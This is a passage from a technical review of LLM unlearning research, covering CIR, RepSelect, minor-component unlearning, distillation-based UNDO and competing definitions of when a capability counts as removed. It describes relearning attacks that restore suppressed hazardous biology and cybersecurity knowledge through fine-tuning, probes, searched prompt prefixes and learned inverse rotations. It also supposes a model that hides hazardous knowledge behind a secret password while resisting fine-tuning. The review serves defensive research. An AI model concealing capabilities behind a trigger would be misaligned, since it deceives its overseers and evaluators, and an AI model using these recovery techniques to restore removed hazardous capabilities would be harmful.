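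The inserted matrix may not be an exact projection either. When a request arrives, the published algorithm gives Q perpendicular rows of length 1, but it then updates Q by ordinary gradient steps, which don't keep the rows perpendicular or their lengths at 1. If a single row shrank to length 0.9, the matrix would keep 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the component along that row, and a later layer could amplify it.

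### Filtering the update and leaving the hidden states alone

The second approach also uses projections, but applies them to the training update. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, start from the way a training step on one text affects other texts. Suppose a layer computes z = Wa, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z. One training step with learning rate η changes W by −ηgaᵀ. For some other input b, the layer's output then changes by

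−ηg(aᵀb),

so the step affects b in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs.

Suppose the input for "The capital of France is" is (3, 1, 0) and the input for "The capital of Spain is" is (3, 0, 1). The first coordinate represents what the sentences share, such as asking for a capital. The dot product of the France input with itself is 10, and with the Spain input it is 9. A step that lowers the score for "Paris" after the first sentence therefore has 90% as much effect on the layer's output for the second. To measure this overlap, Sondej and Yang compared the weight updates for different facts in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The update for the Paris fact had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for the Madrid fact, 0.54 with the Paris fact in German, 0.16 with the Paris fact in Russian, and 0.10 with "Salt contains sodium". Unlearning a fact in English may therefore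 damage a similarly worded English fact more than it damages the same fact in Russian.

CIR projects the common part out of a before computing the update, so in the example (3, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0). The update changes the output for the French input by −ηg and does not change the output for the Spanish one. CIR does not alter the hidden states while the model runs, so the layer still receives (3, 1, 0), and a probe on its input would read all three coordinates.

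An attacker's updates don't go through this filter. Retraining on the Spanish fact uses the full input (3, 0, 1), so it still affects the output for the French one. What it strengthens there depends on g. If g only favours the token "Madrid", the change doesn't help the model to answer "Paris". But if unlearning had also weakened something that both answers need, such as a general tendency to name a city, retraining on Madrid would repair it for Paris as well. CIR therefore filters the gradients too. For each feed-forward module, it

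1. runs the forget set through the model and records the inputs a and the gradients g,
2. computes the mean and the directions of greatest variation (principal components) of each,
3. projects the mean and the top 24 components out of every a, and the mean and the top 36 out of every g,
4. multiplies the filtered vectors together to get the weight update, and recomputes the components after each pass through the data.

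The loss is related to the one used for circuit breakers. Adding a long vector is enough to satisfy the circuit-breaker loss, so Sondej and Yang replace its cosine with a dot product. They also apply the modified loss to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks before these are added to the rest of the hidden state.

#### Damage as a warning sign

In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang recorded the accuracy on hazardous questions when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Fine-tuning afterwards raised accuracy no higher than that recorded level. The forgetting that came without measurable damage therefore survived, but fine-tuning could usually reverse any further forgetting. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not carry over to other models. The result could explain the near-complete recovery in Deeb and Roger's tests, which allowed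 up to 5% damage.

The main comparison stopped CIR when loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let the rival methods go to 3%. After relearning on a separate group of facts, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best rival's on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are so large partly because the best rival's reduction was tiny. For example, if one method lowers accuracy by 40 points and another by half a point, the ratio is 80.

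*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* later replicated CIR with the same kind of loss on Llama-3.1-8B. After relearning, accuracy was 29.7% on biology and 37.2% on cybersecurity, compared with 64.0% and 57.6% for the original model and 25% for guessing. Relearning therefore recovered very little of the biology accuracy. Part of the recovery on cybersecurity may reflect better guessing. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions where the attack raised accuracy, a pattern that a model can learn from other questions.

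### RepSelect's single update

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, simplify this procedure and extend it to unwanted tendencies, such as flattery. A model may show a tendency only rarely, in which case the forget set activates little of what the edit should target. RepSelect therefore makes the model worse before unlearning:

1. Train a small removable adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the unwanted behaviour is active.
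2. With the adapter on, add up the gradients for the whole forget set into one matrix G per module, without changing the weights.
3. Decompose G into components, each a column times a row with a strength σᵢ (its singular value), and keep track of the 512 strongest.
4. Shrink the strong components on both the input side and the output side.
5. Discard the adapter and subtract a multiple of the filtered G from the original weights, once.

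Step 4 divides each component by σᵢ/σ_min on each side, where σ_min is the smallest of the tracked strengths. A component of strength σᵢ ends up with strength σ_min²/σᵢ. Strengths of 100, 10 and 1 become 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the strongest component of the update becomes the weakest. As with CIR, the hidden states keep all their directions at run time.

#### Where the edits and the attack overlap

Sondej and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning fails because it changes the same directions that fine-tuning changes. To test this, they found the principal components of one layer's inputs on hazardous biology texts, then measured the share of each weight update that lay along the top 50. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 34% for a simulated attacker's update, 33–41% for the four rival methods they measured, and about 6% for RepSelect. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 50–62% for the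 attacker and the rivals and about 4% for RepSelect.

These percentages are shares of the update within the few hundred components that the researchers analysed, not of the whole update. An even spread over 400 components would put 12.5% in the top 50. The attacker's update puts more than that in the top 50, but in Llama about two thirds of the measured part lies outside them.

Sondej and colleagues also make the questionable claim that the top components are "not forget-specific at all" while the weaker ones are forget-specific. In Llama, the top ten components account for 19.3% of the variation on hazardous texts and 4.5% on ordinary biology texts, a ratio of 4.3. For components 300 to 400, the figures are 5.0% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.4. By this measure, the top components are more characteristic of the forget set than the weaker ones. They seem to represent its general subject, since the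 researchers found that some of them correspond to words like "virus" and "outbreaks", while weaker ones correspond to details such as the name of a particular virus strain. A better explanation may be that the top components are common to many facts within the forget set, so an attacker who retrains on some of those facts will also repair whatever they share with the rest.

A short theorem expresses the hoped-for protection. Suppose unlearning avoids the top k components of G entirely, and the attacker's total update is a multiple of G. The share of the attacker's update (in squared length) that touches the edited subspace is then

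(σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

With strengths of 10, 3 and 1 and k = 1, the share is 10/110, or about 9%. The assumptions favour the defence, because a real attacker's gradients come from the edited model, whose errors differ from the original's. Because the share is still above zero, the attacker can also compensate by taking more steps.

#### How much stays forgotten

Sondej and colleagues tested three models on five forget sets: hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity, facts about famous people, abuse of animals, and sycophancy. They stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by the same small amount, then fine-tuned the model on examples separate from the test. They measured the average probability per token that the model assigned to the unwanted answer. In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, the reduction that remained after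 fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best rival.

For hazardous biology in Llama, the probability after fine-tuning was 16.8% without unlearning, 14.8% with NPO and 3.8% with RepSelect. But NPO had forgotten very little before fine-tuning, because the limit on side effects stopped it at 13.7%, compared with 16.0% for the original model. The experiment therefore shows that RepSelect can forget with few side effects, but provides little evidence about whether NPO's forgetting lasts. In a further test that partly answers this objection, the researchers relaxed the limit by a factor of up to 30, and all the rival methods still ended above 11% after fine-tuning.

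The model also became worse at writing out the answers. After unlearning and relearning, its output contained 16.9% of the words in the correct answers, down from 28.3% originally. The best competing method left that figure at 25.2%. The model's MMLU accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original's.

The results for tendencies are weaker. Unlearning lowered the Llama model's probability for responses about abusing animals from 15.6% to 12.8%, but fine-tuning then raised it to 17.8%, above its level before unlearning. RepSelect did better than its rivals here only because their models ended up with even higher probabilities after the same fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues point out that small differences per token compound, so a 13% reduction per token leaves a 50-token answer with 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. But that calculation applies to one exact wording,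 and a model can word abusive advice in many ways.

RepSelect's forget set for biology consisted of three paraphrases of each fact in the benchmark, including those used in the test. This suits a developer who can list what the model should forget. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that covering biology and cybersecurity properly would take orders of magnitude more facts, and that nobody could safely publish such a collection.

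#### Attackers who know the method

When a defence avoids certain directions, an attacker can concentrate on the others. Sondej and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker the same filter, which estimates the strong components from the attacker's own data and shrinks them in its updates. On biology in Llama, the filtered attack raised the answer probability from 1.7% to 2.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.3%. In separate runs, an attacker that removed the 512 strongest components and trained only in what remained reached 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

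Knowing where the edit lies therefore gave the attacker no advantage. By the rank-one argument, this may be because repairing a deletion requires both the column v *and* the row u. The attacker can use the filter to find roughly where to look, but the attacker's data are about other facts and don't determine the deleted content. If this is right, that content is hard to reconstruct from what the attacker has, which is a stronger property than being hard to reach. It would not protect against someone who already has texts stating the forgotten facts, but that person has less need of the model.

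Both informed attacks restrict the weights to a smaller range of changes than ordinary fine-tuning allows. Sondej and colleagues ask other researchers to design different attacks.

### Changing the loss instead of the update

Minor Component Unlearning, the method proposed in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, moves the projection to yet another place. CIR computes an ordinary loss and filters the update that comes out of it. The minor-components method removes the mean and the dominant components from the hidden states *inside the loss*. For RMU, the forget loss becomes

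‖Ph − cu‖²,

where P is the projection, and u and c are the direction and length of RMU's random target, as before. The model itself still passes the full h to its next layer. But the loss no longer depends on the dominant components of h, so training has no direct reason to change them.

The paper derives a formula for how quickly fine-tuning undoes a change along component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T).

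Here σₖ² is the variance of the hidden states along the component, T is the number of fine-tuning steps, and c is now a positive constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time fine-tuning has undone 99% of the change along the first, it has undone about 4.5% along the second. Undoing 99% along the second takes 100 times as many steps. The formula alone therefore predicts slow recovery rather than none. The paper adds that gradients from different texts tend to cancel out along minor components, so extra steps may not help. The formula treats the network as approximately linear and is at best a guide to the pattern of recovery.

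The table shows the average probability of the correct option for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after fine-tuning on separate facts. All rows use Sondej and Yang's loss. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) trains the model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the forgetting.

| Added to the loss | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
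|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| Minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| CIR and minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| CIR and SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |

Changing the loss alone prevented little of the recovery. CIR provided most of the protection, and the new loss added a few points. The paper describes SAM's benefits as limited, but on cybersecurity, CIR combined with SAM did better than CIR combined with the paper's own method.

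The models in the table start from different accuracies. CIR's 20.2%, for example, is below chance, so some of its later rise may only be a return to guessing. The paper therefore also compares checkpoints with almost equal accuracy before relearning. On cybersecurity, accuracy rose from about 24% to 38.9% with CIR alone and to 32.6% with both methods. On biology, it rose from about 23% to 29.6% and 25.4%, respectively. The choice of directions to remove from the loss also matters. Removing 32 random or middle-ranked directions instead of the dominant ones left cybersecurity accuracy at about 37% after relearning, no better than CIR alone.

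This paper tested a different informed attacker, who has the original model and trains the edited one to reproduce the original's internal activations on known facts. A real attacker who already had the original would have no reason to do this, but the test shows how much of the old computation can be recovered after the edit. On cybersecurity, a model unlearned by gradient ascent returned to 58.6%, the CIR model reached 35.8%, and the model with both methods reached 28.7%.

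### Distance from the original weights

None of these experiments includes a language model that never learned the facts, because training one takes too much compute. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted* with image classifiers, which take less compute to train. They made classifiers forget particular training images, after which accuracy on those images was around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images, brought accuracy on them back to nearly 100% with a wide variety of unlearning methods. A network trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

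The control network trained from scratch did not improve, so at least for these classifiers, the unlearned network can't have learned the answers from the retain set. The recovered accuracy must have come from information still in its weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues could predict which models would resist relearning from two properties of the weights. One is the L₂ distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ. The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the networks with weights

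(1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

for t between 0 and 1. Two networks are linearly connected if performance stays good all along this line. If it does, fine-tuning can slide back towards the original without having to pass through worse networks. Their own methods use this finding by regularizing the weights during unlearning, and achieve the best resistance in their comparison.

However, distance can't be the cause of the resistance. Suppose we rotate an unlearned network's hidden states by an orthogonal matrix Q and rotate all the weights that read them to match. The weights may now be very far from the original, and the straight line between the two may pass through useless networks, but the rotated network computes exactly what it did before. It also relearns at the same speed under plain gradient descent, because the gradient for QW is Q times the gradient for W, so each step is a rotated copy of the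 step on the unrotated network. The distance must therefore be a sign of something that the unlearning methods in the study did to the computation, and a developer who increased it by other means might gain no resistance.

The result also need not conflict with Sondej and Yang's finding that the forgetting that lasted hardly disturbed the model, because distance in weight space and disruption to the model are different measures. An edit along directions where ordinary text varies little can change the weights a lot but have mild effects. For example, if an input coordinate is usually around 0.01, changing its weight by 1 changes the output by only about 0.01. Establishing whether CIR and RepSelect work this way would require measuring how far they move the weights.

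### Training a new network on the old one's answers

The most direct way to leave the old weights behind is not to start from them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, make the case that training a model's outputs, however successfully, suppresses a capability without removing it. Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of

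log(p_teacher / p_student)

over tokens drawn from the teacher's probabilities, which is zero only if the two networks give the same probabilities.

Their key experiment tests unlearning under ideal conditions. They trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" with the same design on only the English. Researchers usually have to guess how a model without the capability would behave, but here the oracle's outputs show it. They then trained two students to match those outputs on both languages, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. In both cases the divergence between the student's outputs and the oracle's fell almost to zero, so an ordinary test of outputs could hardly have distinguished either student from the oracle.

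Then they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that started from the reference model learned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern was the same in an experiment where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The oracle had never learned the capability, so its progress shows how much a model learns from the fine-tuning data alone, and the first student's extra speed must come from its old weights.

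A developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They applied gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, or a method that trains for maximally uncertain outputs, and then distilled the result into a network with random weights. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This fits the earlier findings about added vectors. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so distillation doesn't push it to rebuild a capability that is absent from them. The student can also inherit the teacher's faults. In arithmetic, RMU produced a poor teacher, with 62% accuracy on the operations to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, and its student resisted relearning less well.

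#### Paying for part of a new network

Distilling into random weights costs a whole new training run. UNDO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, starts the student somewhere between the unlearned model and a random network:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN.

N is random noise, α sets how much damage to do, and β scales the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. With more damage, the repair takes longer and the forgetting is harder to reverse. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. It also requires labeling only about 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO makes unlearning on WMDP more robust too.

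The noise isn't essential, since setting β to zero can also work. The damage then consists of multiplying every weight by 1 − α, and dividing by 1 − α would undo it exactly. The removal still lasts because the training that follows rebuilds the network from outputs that don't contain the capability. In the rank-one repair, by contrast, training could easily fill the gap even though the operation that left it can't be inverted.

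For a large model, 60–80% of a full training run is a lot of compute. This is easier to justify if the developer already planned to distil the model, as companies often do to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because unlearning the large model first would add little compute.

#### Can an edit do as well?

Sondej and colleagues accept that distillation works but consider it a solution for a different situation, since it takes about as much compute as pretraining. One RepSelect run takes 5 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. They present their results as evidence that an edit to a finished model can withstand fine-tuning if it avoids the directions that fine-tuning easily reaches.

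The oracle experiment doesn't rule this out. It shows that matching the right outputs isn't enough when training starts from the old weights and can take the easiest route. RepSelect also starts from the old weights and uses a loss on outputs, but its filter blocks that route. The experiment leaves open whether another route leads to removal.

RepSelect has passed an easier test than the one Lee and colleagues used. It removed a few hundred facts, and its attacker retrained on different facts, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to remove a whole language, and their attacker retrained on that language. Korean can't be divided into two halves that reveal nothing about each other, as Deeb and Roger's test requires, because grammar and common words appear in nearly every sentence. RepSelect leaves these shared, dominant components unchanged, so it may have no good way to remove a capability of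 this kind. Its weaker results on tendencies are consistent with this, and Sondej and Yang warned that harmful tendencies might depend on representations too common for their filter to single out.

The two studies also measure success against different baselines. RepSelect's figures compare it with other unlearning methods and with the original model, but not with a Llama model that had never read the forgotten facts. Without knowing how fast such a model would learn from the attacker's data, we can't tell whether some of the 3.8% that remains after fine-tuning is new learning or all of it is old knowledge. Lee and colleagues can make this comparison because their models are small enough to train twice.

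## Does a suppressed capability count as removed?

Researchers disagree about whether a suppressed capability counts as removed, partly because they use "removed" in at least four ways. It can mean that the model no longer shows the capability in its outputs, that the information can't be decoded from its hidden states, that recovering the capability takes as much effort as learning it, or that the model matches one that never trained on the material. An edit that meets one of these standards can fail another.

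### Four standards

Under the output standard, a capability counts as removed if the model fails at it in every use that its developer permits. The case for this standard is that a model does harm mostly through its outputs. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing the influence of training data and suppressing content in outputs, and think that interested parties often want suppression. They cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court expected Google to hide certain personal information from search results but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. WMDP applies the output standard, since it scores only answers. The standard is hard to verify because the permitted uses cover far more prompts than anyone can test.

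Reisizadeh and colleagues hold the decoding standard, under which true unlearning makes the information unrecoverable from both the outputs and the hidden states. Its advantage is that nobody has to guess which attack will come, because later layers can't use information that the hidden state lacks. Goel and colleagues compare it to software security, where reading the source code gives more assurance than attacking a program from outside. In their Llama models, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with the success of fine-tuning attacks, compared with 0.41 for membership inference, a method for guessing whether a text was in the training data.

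This standard needs a limit on what counts as decoding. Whether a photograph shows an airplane depends only on its pixels, so a powerful enough decoder could find the answer in any hidden state that preserves the pixels, even in a network with random weights. A question about the year of a stag party is different, because it doesn't contain the answer.

The recovery-cost standard compares two costs. Let C_edited be the lowest cost of bringing the edited model up to some score on the capability, and C_new the cost of teaching a comparable model that never had it. The capability counts as removed if

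C_edited / C_new ≈ 1.

One standard compares the training needed to recover a capability with the training needed to learn it. If recovery takes 50 steps and learning takes 500, the ratio is 0.1. Lee and colleagues use this standard when they compare relearning speed with that of an oracle. Deeb and Roger similarly ask whether unlearning removes information from the weights or just makes it harder to access. The standard is appealing because it measures how much work the edit creates for an attacker. But an experiment can only put an upper bound on that work, because somebody may later find an easier recovery method.

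Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, hold the never-trained standard. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for edits whose result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the forget set:

distance(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ.

The distance is between two probability distributions because random variation in training produces a slightly different model each time. This standard has a fixed target, so it can also detect forgetting that goes too far. For example, a retrained model may still answer some questions about the forgotten material, so an edited model that refuses them all differs from it. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) applies the same idea to single facts, requiring the edited model to be as uncertain about the answer as a model trained without that fact.

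Yoon and colleagues accept that making a model not answer is often enough to control its outputs, but they object to calling this unlearning. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical reasoning data that the company had no right to use. If the company later makes the model refuse every question from that dataset, the model may pass an output test and still be better at mathematics because of the data.

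### Which model never had the capability?

The never-trained standard is harder to apply to a capability than to a list of records. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two goals that papers often confuse. Untraining removes the influence of the examples in the forget set, while unlearning, in the paper's sense, removes the influence of every training example of the behaviour, including those outside the forget set. If the training data has 1,000 texts on virology and the forget set has 50 of them, a model retrained without the 50 has still learned from the other 950, so it is the right reference for untraining but not for removing knowledge of virology.

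Some capabilities have no suitable reference. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a network may learn from many different images, so there is no natural set of images to leave out. They exclude such general capabilities from their definition.

Even a correct reference model may be able to do what the developer wanted to prevent. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator that was trained only on openly licensed pictures but can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's holiday photographs from Disney World. Similarly, somebody could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and removing all of that chemistry would take away too much. An edited model that matched such a reference would meet the never-trained standard and still be unsafe.

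Nobody can verify the match by inspecting a single model, either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, point out that different datasets can produce the same model. For example, a "model" that only stores the average of its training data stores 2 whether it is trained on 1, 2 and 3 or on just 1 and 3. A developer could therefore honour a request to delete the 2 without changing the model, and an inspector couldn't tell whether the 2 had ever been in the training data. They conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it used. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also finds that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, and instead uses a statistical independence condition that an auditor can check.

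This objection matters most for privacy, where the issue is the history of the data. For a hazardous capability, the concern is what people can get the model to do, regardless of its history.

### Four test cases

The running example helps to compare the standards. In each case below, an ordinary user sees a model that lacks the capability.

1. A rotation has moved the feature into an empty third coordinate that no reader uses, so the states are (0, 4, 3) and (0, 4, −3). Somebody has the rotation matrix Q and can apply its inverse, Qᵀ.
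2. The rotation is the same, but nobody has Q. A few examples are enough to learn the inverse.
3. A deletion built into one layer turns both states into (0, 4), but that layer's inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), still differ.
4. The model never learned the capability, but its other features let a probe build it, as with the networks that had never seen an airplane.

| Case | Outputs fail | Nothing to decode | Recovery costs as much as learning | Matches a never-trained model |
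|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, inverse known | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rotation, inverse learnable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deletion at one layer | Yes | Only at that layer | Depends on the data available | No |
| Never learned | Usually | No | Yes | Yes |

Few people would say that a rotation removes a capability when one multiplication can undo it, or that a network knows about airplanes when it has never seen one. A useful standard should be consistent with both judgements. Under the output standard, the rotated capability wrongly counts as removed. Under the decoding standard, the network that never saw airplanes wrongly counts as knowing about them, unless the test includes a baseline. The never-trained and recovery standards give the right result in both cases. Developers can rarely train the reference model that the never-trained standard requires, so it is more practical to measure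 how hard a capability is to recover, although this also requires an estimate of how fast a model without the capability would learn it.

The last column assumes that the comparison includes the model's internals. Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to be measured between weights or between behaviours, and this choice can change whether a capability counts as removed. The student that Lee and colleagues trained from the old weights would match the oracle if only behaviour were compared. It would fail a comparison of weights, because two models with the same distribution of weights would relearn at the same speed, and these did not.

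The table also shows why the standards can't be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) proposes three levels: suppressed outputs, weakened internal representations, and outputs and representations that contain no information attributable to the removed data. Under this scheme, suppression is enough against outsiders who can only send ordinary prompts. Without the word "attributable", a model that never learned the capability would fail the third level, because a probe can still build the capability from other features.

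#### Does it matter that nobody knows the inverse?

An unknown rotation may sound like encryption with a lost key, but it offers little of that protection. Suppose two classes of hidden states lie at +m and −m along some direction, with random noise of standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A researcher estimates the direction by subtracting one class's average from the other's, using n labelled examples of each. The estimate's squared cosine with the true direction is about

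1 / (1 + dσ² / (2nm²)).

For m = 3 and d = 4,096, ten examples per class give a cosine of 0.90 if σ is 0.1. If σ is 1, ten examples per class give only 0.2, and it takes about 1,000 to reach 0.90. These numbers are the same before and after a rotation, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. After the rotation, the model can no longer use its existing reader, but the direction is no harder to find for anyone starting without one.

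One rotation may also move the directions of many facts together. Learning to reverse the rotation for some of those facts then reverses it for the others, provided that the facts used for learning cover all the rotated directions. Deeb and Roger test for this pattern.

If finding the inverse rotation were as hard as learning the capability, the capability would count as removed under a standard based on difficulty of recovery, even though the model would still contain all the information. That seems acceptable for safety as long as nobody has the inverse. It would not satisfy someone with a legal right to have their personal data deleted from the model.

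### What linear recoverability shows

A probe that outputs answers from the hidden state is a single matrix, and it can have the same shape as the model's output layer. Replacing the output layer with the probe would make the model answer again, because the parts that process the question, retrieve the fact and write it to the hidden state still work. It is hard to argue that a capability is gone when replacing one matrix would restore it.

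This argument depends on where the information in the matrix came from, since a probe can also learn answers from its own training data. The argument is convincing when the probe does better than the same probe does on a model that was never trained on the facts.

A model may also not use information that a probe can decode from it. For example, Rupa and Andy's model kept reciting memorized texts without the direction their probe had found.

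The probes of Goel and colleagues detect whether a text belongs to the forget set, but this doesn't show that the model still has the capability. A person can recognise Russian without being able to read it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour that stays well above a baseline across many queries and prompts. A probe that reads one property from one layer doesn't demonstrate such behaviour. Even a probe that identifies the right virus bypasses all the later layers, which the model may need for a task with many steps, such as planning an experiment.

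*The Master Key Hypothesis* also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require explicit training. Evidence that a capability is latent is stronger when it comes from the model's own later layers, as when Zephyr-7B recovered after researchers deleted the vector RMU had added. A probe gives less direct evidence because it adds its own weights.

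Failure to decode knowledge from a model can also mislead, because probes could miss knowledge stored in other forms. On TOFU, Goel and colleagues measured 0.41 bits of residual knowledge in a Llama model after gradient ascent, 0.08 after RMU, and 0.002 in a model retrained without the forget set. By this measure, RMU removed more than gradient ascent. But Łucki and colleagues, using different models and data on hazardous biology, found that RMU was the easier of two unlearning methods to reverse.

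### What someone must already know

To find the right direction, an attacker needs a way to recognise it. If the hidden states form two clusters, at (0, 4, 3) and (0, 4, −3), the attacker can tell that some yes-or-no feature lies along the third coordinate, and then needs only one labelled example to learn which cluster means yes.

How much the attacker has to know therefore depends on how the model stores the facts. If 20 unrelated yes-or-no facts share one direction, knowing one answer also settles the sign for the other 19. If each fact has its own direction, the attacker needs one bit per fact, which amounts to knowing all 20 answers in advance. In that case, a probe can confirm that the model still stores the answers, but an attacker can't use it to learn any they don't already know.

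Published tests differ in how much prior knowledge they require. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their probes on most of the correct answers, Deeb and Roger gave their attacker some of the facts, and the 2024 test on Zephyr-7B needed the original model for comparison. Łucki and colleagues reversed most of RMU's effect using only ten general biology texts.

Developers and regulators who audit a model have the answers and often the original model, so their success with a probe may overstate what an outsider could do. The result with ten biology texts is more worrying because it requires so little data.

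An attacker also has to judge whether the recovered answers are right. In the test on six unlearned copies of Llama, fewer than half of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. A novice couldn't easily tell these from the rest, although an expert might.

### How the answer depends on access

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey, make a removal claim relative to the tests behind it. Their condition has the form

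V(p, a, h) ≤ ε for every p, a and h,

where V measures how much of the unwanted influence remains. It depends on the path p by which the information could come out, the kind of access or attack a, and the time h since the edit. (The tolerance ε may differ between paths.) The model must also keep its other abilities. If nobody has tested some required combination, the claim is unsupported for that combination, even if every other test went well.

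#### A model behind an interface

Users who can only send prompts can't apply an inverse rotation or train a probe, so both rotations and the deletion may remain effective against them. The output standard is reasonable for these users. The company can also check prompts and answers with separate filters, though Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter has to contain information about whatever it blocks. The system as a whole therefore still contains the knowledge, even if the model doesn't.

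"Permitted use" has to include hostile prompts, since the company can't control what its users intend. Someone with a copy of the weights could search for a prefix that restores the answers, as Łucki and colleagues did, and others could paste it into the interface. Users can also put the missing information in the prompt. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model can then reason about the material it had forgotten, which is equally true of a model that never learned it.

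A company that later trains its model on harmless data may undo its own edit, as the recovery after arithmetic training suggests. It would have to repeat its tests after every update.

#### A model that customers can fine-tune

Rotation is a practical problem when a company lets customers fine-tune its model, because they can train the model to use the rotated information without knowing that it was rotated. The company can keep a projection that deletes the relevant directions in place during fine-tuning and limit which weights change. Screening customers' data for dangerous subjects would help less, since harmless data can also restore a capability.

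*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that makes a model forget everything outside one chosen domain. Fine-tuning the resulting model on just 400 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised the attack success rate to about 40%. The paper concludes that the harmful capabilities were suppressed rather than erased, and recommends the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

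#### A model with published weights

Once the weights are public, anyone can remove a projection, train probes at every layer and fine-tune without supervision, so the difference between the two methods largely disappears. Even if the developer keeps the rotation Q secret, outsiders can learn its inverse from examples. The strength of a deletion at one layer depends on how hard the missing weights are to learn, because the feature is still available before that layer.

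*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes relearning as the most practically relevant threat to open-weight models. It warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete safety guarantee and recommends combining it with independent audits, monitoring, and access controls in high-risk settings. Developers have to do most of this before they publish the weights, because they can't restrict access to copies that people have already downloaded. Published weights also lack the filters that a company can put around a model it runs itself, as Bogen and colleagues note.

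### Cheap recovery and unlimited fine-tuning

Some researchers who build unlearning methods distinguish three goals: the model no longer shows the capability in its outputs, it resists low-effort recovery, or it resists all fine-tuning. They consider the second the right aim. The first is too fragile because ordinary changes to the model can undo it. The third is too much to ask because somebody with full access, good data and enough compute can teach the capability even to a model that never had it, so C_new is finite even when the removal is perfect.

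Resistance beyond that point would be a different property, and it could hide a failure to remove anything. For example, a model might use its hazardous knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret password, and also resist fine-tuning. Its slow recovery in a relearning test would suggest that the knowledge was gone, but anyone with the password could still use it. Relearning tests are informative about ordinary models partly because those models are easy to fine-tune.

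Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators could expect best efforts rather than perfection, and ask whether a developer took reasonable steps to keep the model from producing the content.

It is hard to decide how easy recovery must be before a capability counts as merely suppressed. If a few hours of fine-tuning on public texts would teach the subject to any model, an edit can meet a standard based on how much training recovery takes and still protect very little. If the weights are published, only one person has to restore the capability, because they can upload the result for everyone else. The relevant threshold is therefore the amount of training available to the best-equipped person likely to try, which may be far more than the few hundred steps in most published tests.
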